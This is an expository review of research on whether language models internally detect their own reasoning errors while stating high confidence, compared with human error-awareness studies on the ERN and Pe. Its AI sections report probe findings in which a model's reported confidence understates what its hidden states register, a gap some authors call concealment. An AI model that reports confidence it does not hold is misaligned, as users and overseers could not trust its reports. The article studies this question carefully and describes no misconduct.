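# Do Language Models Register Their Own Errors Without Reporting Them?

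## What it means to register an error without reporting it

Large language models make mistakes when they reason, and when asked how sure they are, they often rate a wrong answer about as highly as a right one. Yet researchers have found that a simple classifier can often separate the wrong answers from the right ones using the model's internal activations, recorded while it works. Some describe this as knowledge, or awareness, that the model does not report. Most of the experiments used open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Outsiders cannot record the activations of closed commercial systems, so it is uncertain how far the findings apply to the largest ones.

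*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, had to work out how much milk a farmer collects in a week from 52 cows that each give 5 liters a day. The model correctly calculated 52 × 5 = 260 liters a day, but then multiplied by 30, the number of days in a month, instead of 7, and got 7,800 liters instead of 1,820. When asked to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, the model gave a 5, while a classifier that uses the model's activations put the probability of a wrong answer at 0.932. The model also gave a 5 on a problem about discounted tickets that it solved correctly, and there the classifier put the probability of a wrong answer at 0.004.

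Yuan and colleagues write that "the model knows it is wrong but does not say so". Whether "knows" is the right word depends on what the classifier reads, when it reads it, and what it was trained on.

### Hidden states and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers, so even the short cow solution produces thousands of hidden states, each containing 2,048 numbers.

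A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states to predict something, here whether an output is wrong. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, compares it to a stethoscope, since it listens from outside and what it picks up need not be available to the model. The usual choice is logistic regression. The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and squeezes the sum into a probability:

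p(error | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

To train theirs, Yuan and colleagues had the model solve 100 mathematics problems and labeled each solution y = 1 if the final answer was wrong and y = 0 if it was right. They took the hidden state at the last token of each solution and looked for the weights w that make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

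The training loss is large when the probe gave a low probability to what happened. The researchers also added a penalty on large weights and tested the probe on 200 problems it had never seen. Both steps are needed because, with 2,048 weights and only 100 examples, some setting of the weights would fit almost any labels, even random ones. They fitted a probe at each of several layers and kept the layer that did best in cross-validation, which scores each example with a probe trained on the others. They trained only the probes and left the language model unchanged.

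A trace is the full written reasoning for one attempt at a problem, and a step is one part of it. Researchers choose where each step ends. Yuan and colleagues told the model to number its steps. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) instead split traces at blank lines and merged the pieces until each had at least 400 tokens, which is longer than the whole cow solution.

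Researchers compare probes with two cheaper measures of confidence. Stated confidence is whatever the model expresses in words or numbers when someone asks; in the cow example it came from a second prompt, after the answer. Token log-probability requires no question. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the researcher averages the logarithms of the probabilities of the tokens it actually produced. For an answer of L tokens, Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, writes this as

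(1/L) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

A token with probability 1 contributes 0 and a token with probability 0.5 contributes −0.69, so a value near zero means that the wording was highly predictable. Because this measures confidence in the wording, a fluent false sentence can score better than a true one that the model could have phrased in several ways.

### How to score a judge of errors

Suppose a researcher has 100 wrong traces and 100 right ones, and some judge sorts them by how suspect they look. The judge could be a probe, a person, or the model's own stated confidence turned upside down. These counts are invented:

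| Suspicion | Wrong traces | Right traces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | 50 | 2 |
| Medium | 34 | 14 |
| Low | 16 | 84 |

AUROC is the chance that a random wrong trace ranks as more suspect than a random right one, with ties counting half. A judge who guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1. Of the 10,000 possible pairs of a wrong trace and a right one, the wrong trace ranks as more suspect in 7,756 and the two tie in 1,920, which gives an AUROC of 0.87.

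This number leaves out where the judge draws the line for saying "error". Signal detection theory, a framework from the study of perception, treats that separately. Let H be the share of wrong traces that the judge calls errors, and F the share of right traces that it calls errors. The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

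d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where d′ measures how well the judge tells errors from correct answers, and c, the criterion, measures how readily it says "error". A positive c means reluctance.

If the judge outputs "error" at medium or high suspicion, H is 0.84 and F is 0.16, so d′ is about 2 and c is 0. If it outputs "error" only at high suspicion, H drops to 0.50 and F to 0.02. The judge can still tell the two kinds of trace apart equally well, so d′ stays at about 2, but c rises to about 1 and the judge misses 50 of the 100 errors instead of 16. A judge that never outputs "error" would miss all 100, even with the same suspicion ratings and the same AUROC of 0.87.

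In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found something close to this when they asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. The model answered yes every time, although a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. Cacioli points out that two models with the same AUROC can have very different criteria. A model that cannot discriminate needs better training, while one with a badly placed criterion only needs the criterion moved.

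The sign of a published c depends on which answer counts as "yes". In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked models whether their answers were correct, so a tendency to accept wrong answers gives a negative c, −1.34 in their main experiment. If "yes" meant "error", the same tendency would give +1.34.

The formula for d′ assumes two bell curves of equal width, and Fleming and Lau (2014) explain in *How to measure metacognition* that this assumption fails when a judge rates its own decisions. AUROC does not require this assumption, but it changes with the difficulty of the task even if the judge's ability to assess itself stays the same.

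### Four claims inside "knows"

To say that a model knows it has made an error can mean any of these:

1. The error is readable, in that a probe can tell wrong outputs from right ones by the hidden states.
2. The signal concerns this model's own mistake and not only the question.
3. The model uses the signal, so that what it does next depends on it.
4. The model can report it.

Here, "error signal" means a pattern in hidden states that a probe can use to tell wrong outputs from right ones, which is all the first claim requires. The term does not imply awareness. The cow example supports only the claim that a probe can read such a signal. A single trace would be weak evidence even for that, but Yuan and colleagues also report an AUROC of about 0.95 over 200 held-out problems.

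A signal in a model's hidden states that predicts an error may have little to do with the model's own mistake. Kirin gives the example of a teacher who predicts a wrong answer whenever the problem is hard, and is often right without watching the student. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) treat a hidden state as a combination of public features of the question, which any model reading it could represent, and private states, such as whether this model retrieved the fact. They call information about correctness that exists only in the private part privileged knowledge. To look for it, they train one probe on the model's own hidden states and another on a different model's hidden states for the same question, and compare how well the two predict the first model's errors.

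A within-question comparison controls for difficulty more directly by testing whether the probe ranks a model's wrong answer as more suspect than its right answer to the same question. The two answers still differ in their text, so a careful reader might do as well as the probe from the words alone.

Even if the signal does concern the model's own mistake, the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, notes that a hidden state can carry leftover information from earlier processing that no later computation uses. *What do your logits know?* (2026) likewise distinguishes information that is available in a representation from information that has a causal role. To show that a model uses the information, a researcher has to alter the hidden state and see whether the output changes. Kumaran and colleagues did this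 and found positions in the text where a probe could predict the model's verdict on its own answer, but restoring the original hidden states at those positions did nothing to bring the verdict back.

A model may also use an error signal without reporting it. The signal could make the model recheck a line of working but have no effect on the confidence it states when asked. An accurate report doesn't show that the signal produced it, because a model asked whether 7,800 is right can simply redo the sum. The absence of a report is just as hard to interpret, because it may depend on the prompt. When Villuri and colleagues gave their yes-saying model four worked examples, its accuracy rose from 50% to 82%.

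### Before or after the mistake

The first line of the cow solution contains no mistake, so a signal at the end of that line that the answer will be wrong would be error prediction. A response to the mistake after the model has written "30" would be error detection. Detection requires some trace of the mistake itself, while prediction could rest on the problem's difficulty alone. Detection is also the closer parallel to the studies of people whose brains respond to errors they do not report. The probe in the cow example read the last token, which comes after the mistake, so its score of 0.932 could reflect either prediction or detection.

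Where a probe reads therefore matters a great deal. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) reads hidden states at the equals sign of an addition, before the model writes the result, so it studies prediction. Kumaran and colleagues read at the line break just after the answer. It is easy to misjudge the point at which a model has given its answer. To test prediction, Kirin first read everything up to the line that announces the final answer, but later found that 56% of the usable answers in one set had stated the correct conclusion before that line.

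Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, inserted a wrong intermediate result into a chain of arithmetic. A probe detected almost perfectly that the context contained an error, but the same probe was close to chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. The model also didn't make the inserted error itself, so even perfect detection of it leaves open whether models detect their own errors.

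### What the label marks

A probe learns to predict whatever its labels mark. Yuan and colleagues labeled traces by their final answer, so the whole cow solution counts as wrong even though its first line is correct. A high score from such a probe at some step means that traces in this state tend to end in a wrong answer, but the step itself may be correct.

Subhnil and colleagues list three situations that a wrong final answer doesn't distinguish. The problem may be too hard for the model, another attempt might succeed, or a single step may have ruined a trace that until then could still have reached the right answer. A correct final answer can also mislead, because the trace may contain flawed steps.

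Labels on single steps avoid this, but researchers define them in different ways. Sun and colleagues compared the first digit of each addition's result with the first digit of the true sum, since most of the errors in their setting fell there. Subhnil and colleagues sampled fresh continuations from many points along each trace. They defined the failing step as the first sampled point from which no more than a tenth of the continuations reached the right answer, provided the same was true at every later sampled point. A slip that the model later corrects is an error under the first definition but may not count as a failing step under the second, because the trace can still recover.

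### Three readings of the evidence

On all three readings, errors can often be read from hidden states, but the readings differ on the other claims. Yuan and colleagues defend the first, that models detect their errors and hide them behind confident text. The second is that probes mostly pick up the difficulty of the question, whether recall succeeded, and the visible text, so little of what they find is a model's response to its own mistake. Ashuach and colleagues and Kirin supply much of the evidence for this reading. Kumaran and colleagues argue for the third, that a model evaluates its answer after writing it and reports part of the result.

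## How people detect errors they do not report

Psychologists studied error detection well before anyone identified a brain response to errors. Rabbitt (1966) had people respond to a continuous run of signals, choosing among four responses in one task and among ten in two others. Their corrections of wrong responses were 100 to 150 milliseconds faster than equivalent correct responses. After correcting an error, they made their next correct response more slowly than usual.

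In later experiments, Rabbitt gave people no indication that they had made an error, and they still corrected their errors accurately. He then asked people sometimes to correct each error by making the response they should have made, and sometimes to make the same response to every error. They were faster and more accurate when correcting. The common response reports that something went wrong, while a correction may only complete the intended action. So even in these simple tasks, people's behavior registered errors better than their reports did.

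### Two brain responses to errors

In the early 1990s researchers described two electrical responses that follow errors, the error-related negativity (ERN) and the error positivity (Pe). They record both with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp in millionths of a volt (μV). Unrelated activity swamps the response to any single error. Researchers therefore line up many trials at the moment of the response, average the voltage at each time t, and subtract the same average for correct responses:

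Δ(t) = mean voltage after errors − mean voltage after correct responses

The ERN is a sharp dip in this difference over the front and center of the scalp. It peaks 50 to 100 milliseconds after the wrong response and can begin as early as the first electrical activity in the muscles making the response. The Pe is a slower positive wave farther back on the head, from about 200 to 500 milliseconds. *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity* (Dumsky, Maier and colleagues, 2025) measured the ERN as the average voltage at five front and central electrodes over the first 100 milliseconds, and the Pe as the average at five electrodes farther back from 200 to 500 milliseconds. For one common type of error in the study's task, the ERN was −1.25 μV and the Pe was 2.75 μV.

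Most studies trace the ERN to the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, part of the medial frontal cortex on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. The origin of the Pe is less clear. The Pe resembles the P3, a wave that follows any stimulus relevant to the task, and some researchers think the Pe is a P3 triggered by the error itself.

The ERN may reflect a mismatch between the response a person made and the one they should have made, a conflict between two responses that are active at once, or surprise at an outcome worse than expected. Dumsky and colleagues point out that all of these theories require the brain to represent the correct response in some form. The leading account of the Pe is that it reflects accumulating evidence of an error, and that the person reports the error once this evidence passes a criterion.

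### An ERN after errors that people did not report

Most people notice when they press a wrong button, so studying unnoticed errors requires a different task. *Error-related brain potentials are differentially related to awareness of response errors* (Nieuwenhuis, Ridderinkhof and colleagues, 2001) used eye movements. A circle flashed on one side of a screen, and 15 students had to look to the opposite side. A sudden flash draws the eyes, so the students often looked toward the circle first. One second after the flash, a cross appeared where they should have been looking, and they pressed the space bar if they thought they had looked the wrong way first.

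| | Correct | Reported error | Unreported error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of trials | 79.9% | 7.4% | 11.2% |
| Time to start moving the eyes | 323 ms | 194 ms | 200 ms |
| Size of the movement | 9.8° | 8.7° | 7.8° |
| Time from error to correction | | 314 ms | 200 ms |
| Starting time on the next trial, if correct | | 349 ms | 321 ms |

On the remaining 1.5% of trials, the students reported an error after a correct movement. They failed to report about 60% of their errors, although their eyes turned back toward the right place after about 97% of them. The ERN was large after both reported and unreported errors, with no reliable difference between them (p = 0.28), but the Pe was much larger after reported errors. The students slowed down on the trial after an error only if they had reported it.

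The study had only 15 participants, so the lack of a reliable difference in the ERN doesn't establish that it was equal for reported and unreported errors. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues argue that the ERN for unreported errors was no smaller than expected, because those errors were smaller and smaller errors usually produce a smaller ERN. A harder problem is that students reported their errors at least a second after the flash. The researchers acknowledge that a student could have been briefly aware of an error but no longer able to report it.

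In *Cognitive Illusions of Authorship Reveal Hierarchical Error Detection in Skilled Typists*, Logan and Crump (2010) had skilled typists copy words while a computer secretly corrected some of their errors on the screen and inserted errors into some words they had typed correctly. When asked about their errors, the typists tended to go by the screen, taking credit for the corrected words and blame for the inserted errors. But their typing slowed after a real error even when the screen showed the right word, and it did not slow after an inserted one. Logan and Crump concluded that typists have two ways of detecting errors, one based on what appears on the screen and the other on their keystrokes.

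The typists slowed down after errors they did not report, but the students in the eye-movement task did not slow down after theirs, so slowing is not a reliable sign that someone has detected an error without being aware of it. The typing result also does not show what the typists felt. A typist may faintly sense a slip, see the correct word on the screen, and reasonably decide that the feeling was wrong.

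### Awareness without an ERN

If the ERN requires a representation of the correct response, a person who doesn't know the correct response should show no ERN, even if they can tell that they made an error. Dumsky and colleagues designed a task to test this. Participants saw a row of seven letters and had to press one of three keys according to the middle letter. The letters on either side, called flankers, always belonged to a different key, and participants knew that pressing the flankers' key was always an error. On a third of the trials, a meaningless pattern replaced the middle letter, so participants couldn't know which key was right but could still work out that the flankers' key was wrong. After every response, they chose between "correct", "error" and "don't know".

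On trials with no middle letter, 21 of the 33 participants reported most of their flanker errors. They reported 81.6% on average, about the same as when they could see the letter (84.0%). When they had guessed one of the other two keys, they said "don't know" 93% of the time. The flanker errors they reported showed a clear Pe of 2.43 μV, but the ERN was −0.08 μV, indistinguishable from zero.

The missing ERN is less certain than that number makes it seem. Without a middle letter no response counts as correct, so the researchers subtracted correct trials from a condition that showed the letter for 133 milliseconds. When they instead used correct trials from the 250-millisecond condition, the signal was 0.55 μV more negative after flanker errors than after correct responses. They attribute this to a difference between the two sets of correct trials. A direct test of whether the ERN and the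 Pe changed differently across conditions was not quite significant (p = 0.054). The main analysis also excluded the other 12 participants, who reported fewer than 40% of these errors. However, the same laboratory had found a Pe without an ERN in an earlier experiment with this task, in which participants made no reports.

In *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling*, Maier, Di Gregorio and colleagues (2015) compared seven men with damage to the rostral (front) part of the anterior cingulate cortex and the neighboring prefrontal cortex with seven healthy men and seven men with damage outside the frontal lobes. Each man had to press a key to indicate the direction of an arrow while ignoring the arrows above and below it, and then say "right" or "wrong" aloud in Italian.

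The difference between errors and correct responses in the ERN period was −1.79 μV in the patients with cingulate damage, compared with −9.62 μV in the healthy men and −10.6 μV in the other patients. Yet the men with cingulate damage could still say which of their responses were wrong. They scored 0.977 on A′, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The other patients also scored 0.977, and the healthy men scored 0.990. The Pe was similar across the groups too. However, the men with cingulate damage lacked the usual improvement in accuracy on the trial after an error.

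On errors, the voltage in the ERN period was about as negative in these patients as in everyone else. The difference shrank because their correct responses also produced a negative voltage, so the early response no longer separated errors from correct responses. All three groups also scored close to perfect, and a modest loss of awareness could go undetected in a test this easy.

These results make sense if error awareness draws on many kinds of evidence, as Dumsky and colleagues suggest. The review *Error awareness and the insula* lists as evidence activity in the medial frontal cortex, unexpected sensations from the moving limb, conflict between responses, and changes in the autonomic nervous system, which controls heart rate and sweating. The ERN could contribute to awareness in some tasks and be unnecessary in others.

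### Disagreement about the ERN

Many experiments have compared the ERN after noticed and unnoticed errors, and their results conflict. Kirschner, Humann and colleagues (2020), in *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness*, cite seven studies that found no relation between the ERN and awareness and four that found one. They describe the evidence on the Pe as clearer, with a Pe appearing only when people were aware of their errors, but Nieuwenhuis and colleagues found a small Pe after unreported errors.

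Scheffers and Coles (2000) were the first to report a link between the ERN and awareness. They showed people faint letters and asked them to rate each response from "sure incorrect" to "sure correct". The ERN followed the rating, regardless of whether the response was correct. It was large on the few correct trials that people were sure they had got wrong, and small after errors they were sure were correct. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues think this happened because people misread the letters. Someone who misreads a letter has the wrong idea of the correct response, which affects both the ERN and the rating. Maier and colleagues make the same point about tasks with masked or degraded stimuli in general. In such tasks, the ERN and awareness would rise and fall together even if neither caused the other.

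Whether brain activity differs between noticed and unnoticed errors can also depend on the measure. In *Error-related negativity and error awareness in a Go/No-go task*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2020) had people respond to some signals and hold back on others. They found no significant difference in the ERN between noticed and unnoticed errors, but theta rhythms (4 to 8 cycles per second) were stronger for noticed errors.

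### When an unreported error counts as unnoticed

Researchers sort errors into "aware" and "unaware" by what participants report, usually with a button. In some experiments, participants press it only when they think they have made an error, and in others they judge every response. Kirschner and colleagues warn that a button used only for errors can bias people against reporting, especially when the next trial follows quickly. Some "unaware" errors may therefore be ones that people half noticed but did not report. According to Maier and colleagues, differences in the ERN between aware and unaware errors appear more often when participants have to judge every trial.

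In the eye-movement experiment, students pressed a bar only to report errors, which could have greatly reduced the number they reported. They reported 40% of their errors and also pressed the bar on about 2% of correct trials. These averages give a d′ of about 1.8 and a criterion of about 1.2, which is a strong reluctance to say "error". With the same d′ and a neutral criterion, they would have reported about 82% of their errors, but also called about 18% of correct trials errors. This assumes that the students had graded evidence of their errors and reported one when the evidence passed a threshold. If people either notice an eye-movement error or miss it completely, a looser criterion would only have added guesses.

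Nieuwenhuis and colleagues concede that a yes-or-no report could not capture partial awareness. They suggest that the small Pe after unreported errors may have come from trials in which a student was partly aware of an error but decided not to report it.

A cautious criterion can also hide a real link between the ERN and awareness. Suppose a person makes 100 errors and notices 60 of them, with an ERN of −10 μV for those and −4 μV for the other 40. If they report everything they notice, the two groups differ by 6 μV. If they report only 30 of the 60, the remaining 30 join the unreported group and pull its average to −6.6 μV. The difference drops to 3.4 μV, which a small experiment could easily miss. (The numbers are invented.)

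Researchers can sometimes tell whether people fail to report errors because they are reluctant to or because they have little evidence of them. Dumsky and colleagues asked why 12 of their participants reported so few flanker errors when there was no middle letter. If these participants had only been more reluctant to say "error", their average Pe across all errors, reported or not, should have been as large as other participants'. It was smaller, so they probably had less evidence of their errors, though 12 people are too few to be sure.

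*Assessing error awareness without relying on introspective judgment?* (Klein, Ullsperger and Danielmeier, 2013) discusses an experiment by Murphy and colleagues (2012) in which people pressed a button as soon as they noticed an error. The size and timing of the Pe, a brain signal, were more closely related to the button press than to the error, and the Pe could predict the press well before it came. But researchers link the Pe to awareness only because it goes with people's reports, so it cannot by itself show whether someone was aware of an error they did not report. If the Pe appears after such an error, the person may have been aware of it, or the Pe may occur without awareness.

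### Why some systems cannot conclude that they were wrong

According to the review *Metacognition*, Yeung and Summerfield proposed that error detection and confidence are both cases of a more general judgment about one's own decisions. On that view, detecting an error means having very low confidence in what one has just done. Fleming and Daw (2017) express this idea mathematically in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* and compare three models of where confidence comes from.

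All of them describe a person deciding whether dots on a screen are moving left or right. Let s be the true direction, −1 for left and +1 for right. The person has only a noisy internal sample of s, called X_act, drawn from a bell curve centered on s with standard deviation σ. They choose "right" if X_act is above zero and "left" otherwise. Confidence is the probability that the choice is correct, given the information the person has when judging their confidence.

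In a first-order model, the person judges the choice from the same sample that produced it. If both directions are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(s = +1 | X_act) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2·X_act/σ²))

When X_act is positive, this probability is above 0.5, and the person has chosen "right". When X_act is negative, "left" is the more probable answer, and the person has chosen "left". Either way,

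confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−2·|X_act|/σ²)) ≥ 0.5

With σ = 1 and a sample of 0.5, the person chooses "right" with a confidence of 0.73. The confidence is still 0.73 if the dots were actually moving left. A sample close to zero leaves the person unsure, but no sample can make them conclude that the other answer was better, because then they would have chosen it.

Lower confidence after errors does not rule out the first-order model. Misleading samples tend to lie close to zero, so first-order confidence is lower on average when the choice is wrong. As the motion gets stronger, confidence rises for correct choices and falls for errors, a pattern that Fleming and Daw reproduce with all three models. A first-order observer could call every choice with confidence below 0.6 an error and detect errors better than chance. But if its confidence is accurate, at least half of the choices it calls errors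 will be correct.

Many people do far better than that. When the middle letter was visible, the 21 participants in the main analysis of Dumsky and colleagues got about 19% of trials wrong. They reported 85% of those errors and mislabeled only 0.5% of their correct responses as errors, so about 97% of their error reports were correct. The task had three possible answers, so the minimum first-order confidence was one third rather than one half, but even then at most two thirds of their error reports could have been correct. These people must have had some information that did not go into their choice.

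The simplest source of such information is time. In what Fleming and Daw call the postdecisional model, evidence keeps arriving after the choice, and the person judges the choice by the total:

X_conf = X_act + X_new

Suppose X_act is 0.5, so the person chooses "right", and the next sample is −1.5. The total is −1, and with σ = 1 the probability that "right" was correct falls to 0.12, so the person now thinks they made a mistake. This could explain many errors under time pressure, when people respond before they have finished taking in what they saw.

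In the second-order model, the decision and the judgment use two separate but related samples, X_act and X_conf. Each has its own amount of noise, σ_act and σ_conf, and a correlation ρ measures how far their noise goes together. When judging the choice, the person no longer has access to X_act. They have X_conf and know which action a they took, and they combine the two:

P(s | X_conf, a) ∝ P(s | X_conf) × P(a | X_conf, s)

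Suppose both samples have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.5. The person has chosen "right", and X_conf is −1. Based on X_conf alone, the probability that the dots were moving right is only 0.12. But the choice is also evidence, because the process that made it is usually correct. Given this X_conf, the person would have chosen "right" with probability 0.50 if the dots were moving right and 0.12 if they were moving left. Taking the choice into account raises the probability that "right" was correct to 0.35. The person still concludes that they probably made an error, but is less certain than they would be based on X_conf alone.

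Error detection depends on how independent the two samples are. If their correlation, ρ, is 1 and they are equally noisy, the samples are identical and the model becomes first-order again. An evaluator with the same information as the decision-maker will agree with every decision. In Fleming and Daw's simulations, error detection is best when X_conf is precise and not too closely correlated with X_act. Judgments about the choices can then be more accurate than the choices themselves.

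Because the second-order model counts the action as evidence, it predicts that people judge their answers more accurately after giving them than before. Fleming and Daw found support for this in other researchers' published experiment, in which people saw a word and decided whether it solved an anagram they had studied. Confidence ratings made after the decision distinguished right from wrong answers better than ratings made before it. The model also predicts lower overall confidence after the decision. Confidence was lower, but the difference was not significant. Fleming and Daw do not claim that people always judge themselves this way.

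All of the models leave open how low a person's confidence must be before they report an error. A natural threshold is 50%, but people can change it when the rewards change. Someone who is only 35% confident in an answer believes it is probably wrong, but if they report errors only when their confidence is below 20%, a researcher will record the error as unnoticed.

### Explaining one's own behavior

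Fleming and Daw point out that second-order confidence uses the same calculation a person would use to judge someone else's decision. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) had made the related argument that when people explain why they did something, they often infer the cause from common beliefs about what usually causes such behavior, rather than observing it.

In one study, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned the position, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. In another study, people read a file on a job applicant and said which details had influenced their judgment. Their answers closely matched the guesses of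 outsiders who had not read the file, but poorly matched the real effects of those details, except when people judged the applicant's intelligence.

An inferred explanation can still be correct, and the shoppers in the stockings study faced a hard question. The effect of position shows up only across many shoppers, so a single shopper who picked the pair on the right could not have discovered it. Nisbett and Wilson also limited their argument to the causes of behavior, and accepted that people know a good deal about what they are attending to, feeling or planning. People can more easily tell whether they have just pressed the wrong key than why they prefer a pair of stockings, and their answers are often very accurate. But the typists in Logan and Crump's experiment seem to have judged even their own errors partly by inference, relying on the screen as an onlooker would.

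## The case that models detect their errors and hide them

The students in the eye-movement experiment corrected nearly all of their errors but failed to report most of them. Yuan and colleagues argue that language models have a similar gap between what they register and what they report. Their claim requires that a model's hidden states separate its wrong answers from its right ones much better than its words do, even when someone asks how sure it is. They call this gap concealment, but they measure it as the difference between two AUROCs, so the term does not imply that the model intends to deceive anyone.

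### Why a model might represent its own errors

The argument for expecting such a gap predates the experiments on reasoning. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, pointed out that a model must track whether a sentence is true in order to predict what follows it. "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to be followed by a remark that people once believed this, while "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to be followed by something about the other planets. The model has to track this whether it read the sentence or wrote it.

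Azaria and Mitchell think a model writes false sentences it can detect mainly because it produces one token at a time and cannot take any back. For example, "Pluto is the smallest" is a likely opening because Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but few true sentences begin that way. In 2023, GPT-4 completed it by calling Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system, when it is one of the largest. Models also usually pick words partly at random, so they sometimes pick a false word even after giving it a low probability. In either case, evidence of the error could appear in the hidden states only after the model had committed to it.

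To test the idea, Azaria and Mitchell fed 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, to two models with about 7 billion parameters. They trained a classifier on the hidden states for five topics and tested it on the sixth. Its average accuracy was 71% with one model and 83% with the other. When they gave the first model a few labeled examples and asked it to judge the sentences, its accuracy was only 54%. Most of the sentences came from tables of facts, though, so the main result is mostly about falsehoods that a model reads rather than its own mistakes.

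Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions from ten datasets in their own words, and trained probes at many positions in each answer to predict whether it was correct. The probes were accurate right after the question, less accurate as the model wrote, and most accurate at the words that made the answer right or wrong, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The early accuracy may only reflect whether the model can handle the question, but the later peak depends on what the model wrote.

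One of their comparisons was with P(True), the probability a model gives to the word "True" when researchers ask whether its answer is true. This form of self-report preserves degrees of doubt that a one-word reply would lose. On mathematics problems, the probe for one version of Mistral 7B scored an AUROC of 0.92, against 0.60 for P(True) and 0.71 for the lowest token confidence score in the answer. With Llama 3 8B, the token score reached 0.89 and the probe 0.95, so much less of the information about errors could be called hidden.

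Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each question and had the probe choose one. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of questions, including some that the model usually got wrong. All 30 answers were to the same question, so the question's difficulty cannot explain the probe's choice. However, probes trained on one kind of task rarely beat the token scores on another. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have many separate signals tied to particular skills, which is hard to reconcile with one general sense of having made a mistake.

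### Facts that a model ranks correctly but does not write

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave the idea of hidden knowledge a definition. Take a question q, a set of right answers and a set of plausible wrong ones, and a method S that scores each answer. The model's knowledge of the fact, by that method, is

K = (number of right–wrong pairs in which S scores the right answer higher) / (number of pairs)

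This is nearly the same as an AUROC computed within a single question. A model has hidden knowledge if some method that uses its hidden states gives a higher average K than every method that uses only its output probabilities.

They tested this on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, gave these scores:

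| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

The six answers form eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The probability of writing each answer ranks three of these pairs correctly, P(True) ranks five, and the probe ranks all eight. But the probe gave every answer, even "Volvo Buses", less than a 50% chance of being right, so a cutoff of 0.5 would have labelled all six wrong. Its scores separated better answers from worse ones without identifying which were correct.

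Across the three main models, K was on average 40% higher in relative terms with the probe than with the best output measure (a rise from 0.50 to 0.70, for example, would be 40%). The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral 7B and 14% for Llama 3 8B. In a smaller test with Qwen3-32B, it was 12.5%. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts.

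These results concern the answers a model writes more than the confidence it reports. Gekhman and colleagues tried asking the models for verbal confidence scores, but dropped the scores because they worked poorly. P(True) was the best of the output measures in every setting, so asking a model to check an answer brings out some knowledge that it does not use when answering. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

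### Confident words about wrong reasoning

Yuan and colleagues extended the argument from facts to reasoning and compared the probe directly with stated confidence. For Qwen2.5-3B, the model in the cow example, they scored several ways of picking out wrong traces on 200 held-out mathematics problems:

| Method | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Probe on the last token | 0.95 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.82 |
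| P(True) | 0.72 |
| Probe trained without labels | 0.72 |
| Token log-probability | 0.68 |
| Stated confidence | 0.67 |

The model rated its confidence at 4.55 out of 5 on average when it was wrong and 4.87 when it was right. Stated confidence still separated correct traces from incorrect ones better than chance, but a user who saw a 4 or a 5 would have learned little from it.

Yuan and colleagues count a trace as "unfaithful" if the model rates its confidence at 4 or more and the probe gives an error probability above 0.5. Of the wrong traces, 65% met both conditions. Confidence on wrong traces averaged 4.55, so most of them must have met the confidence condition, and the 65% mainly reflects how many errors the probe detected. Yuan and colleagues do not report how many correct traces met both conditions.

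They also trained probes on eight other models, with up to 72 billion parameters. Cross-validation on the 100 training problems gave an AUROC above 0.9 for five of the nine models, but only 0.67 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.70 for Llama 3.1 8B. They tested five models on the separate set of 200 problems. Qwen2.5-3B, the model behind most of the study's other results, did best by a wide margin, while the AUROC for Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 0.92 in cross-validation to 0.72. On multiple-choice science questions, probes trained on mathematics scored about 0.55, close to chance. Probes trained on the science questions did not do much better, scoring 0.54 and 0.69 on held-out questions.

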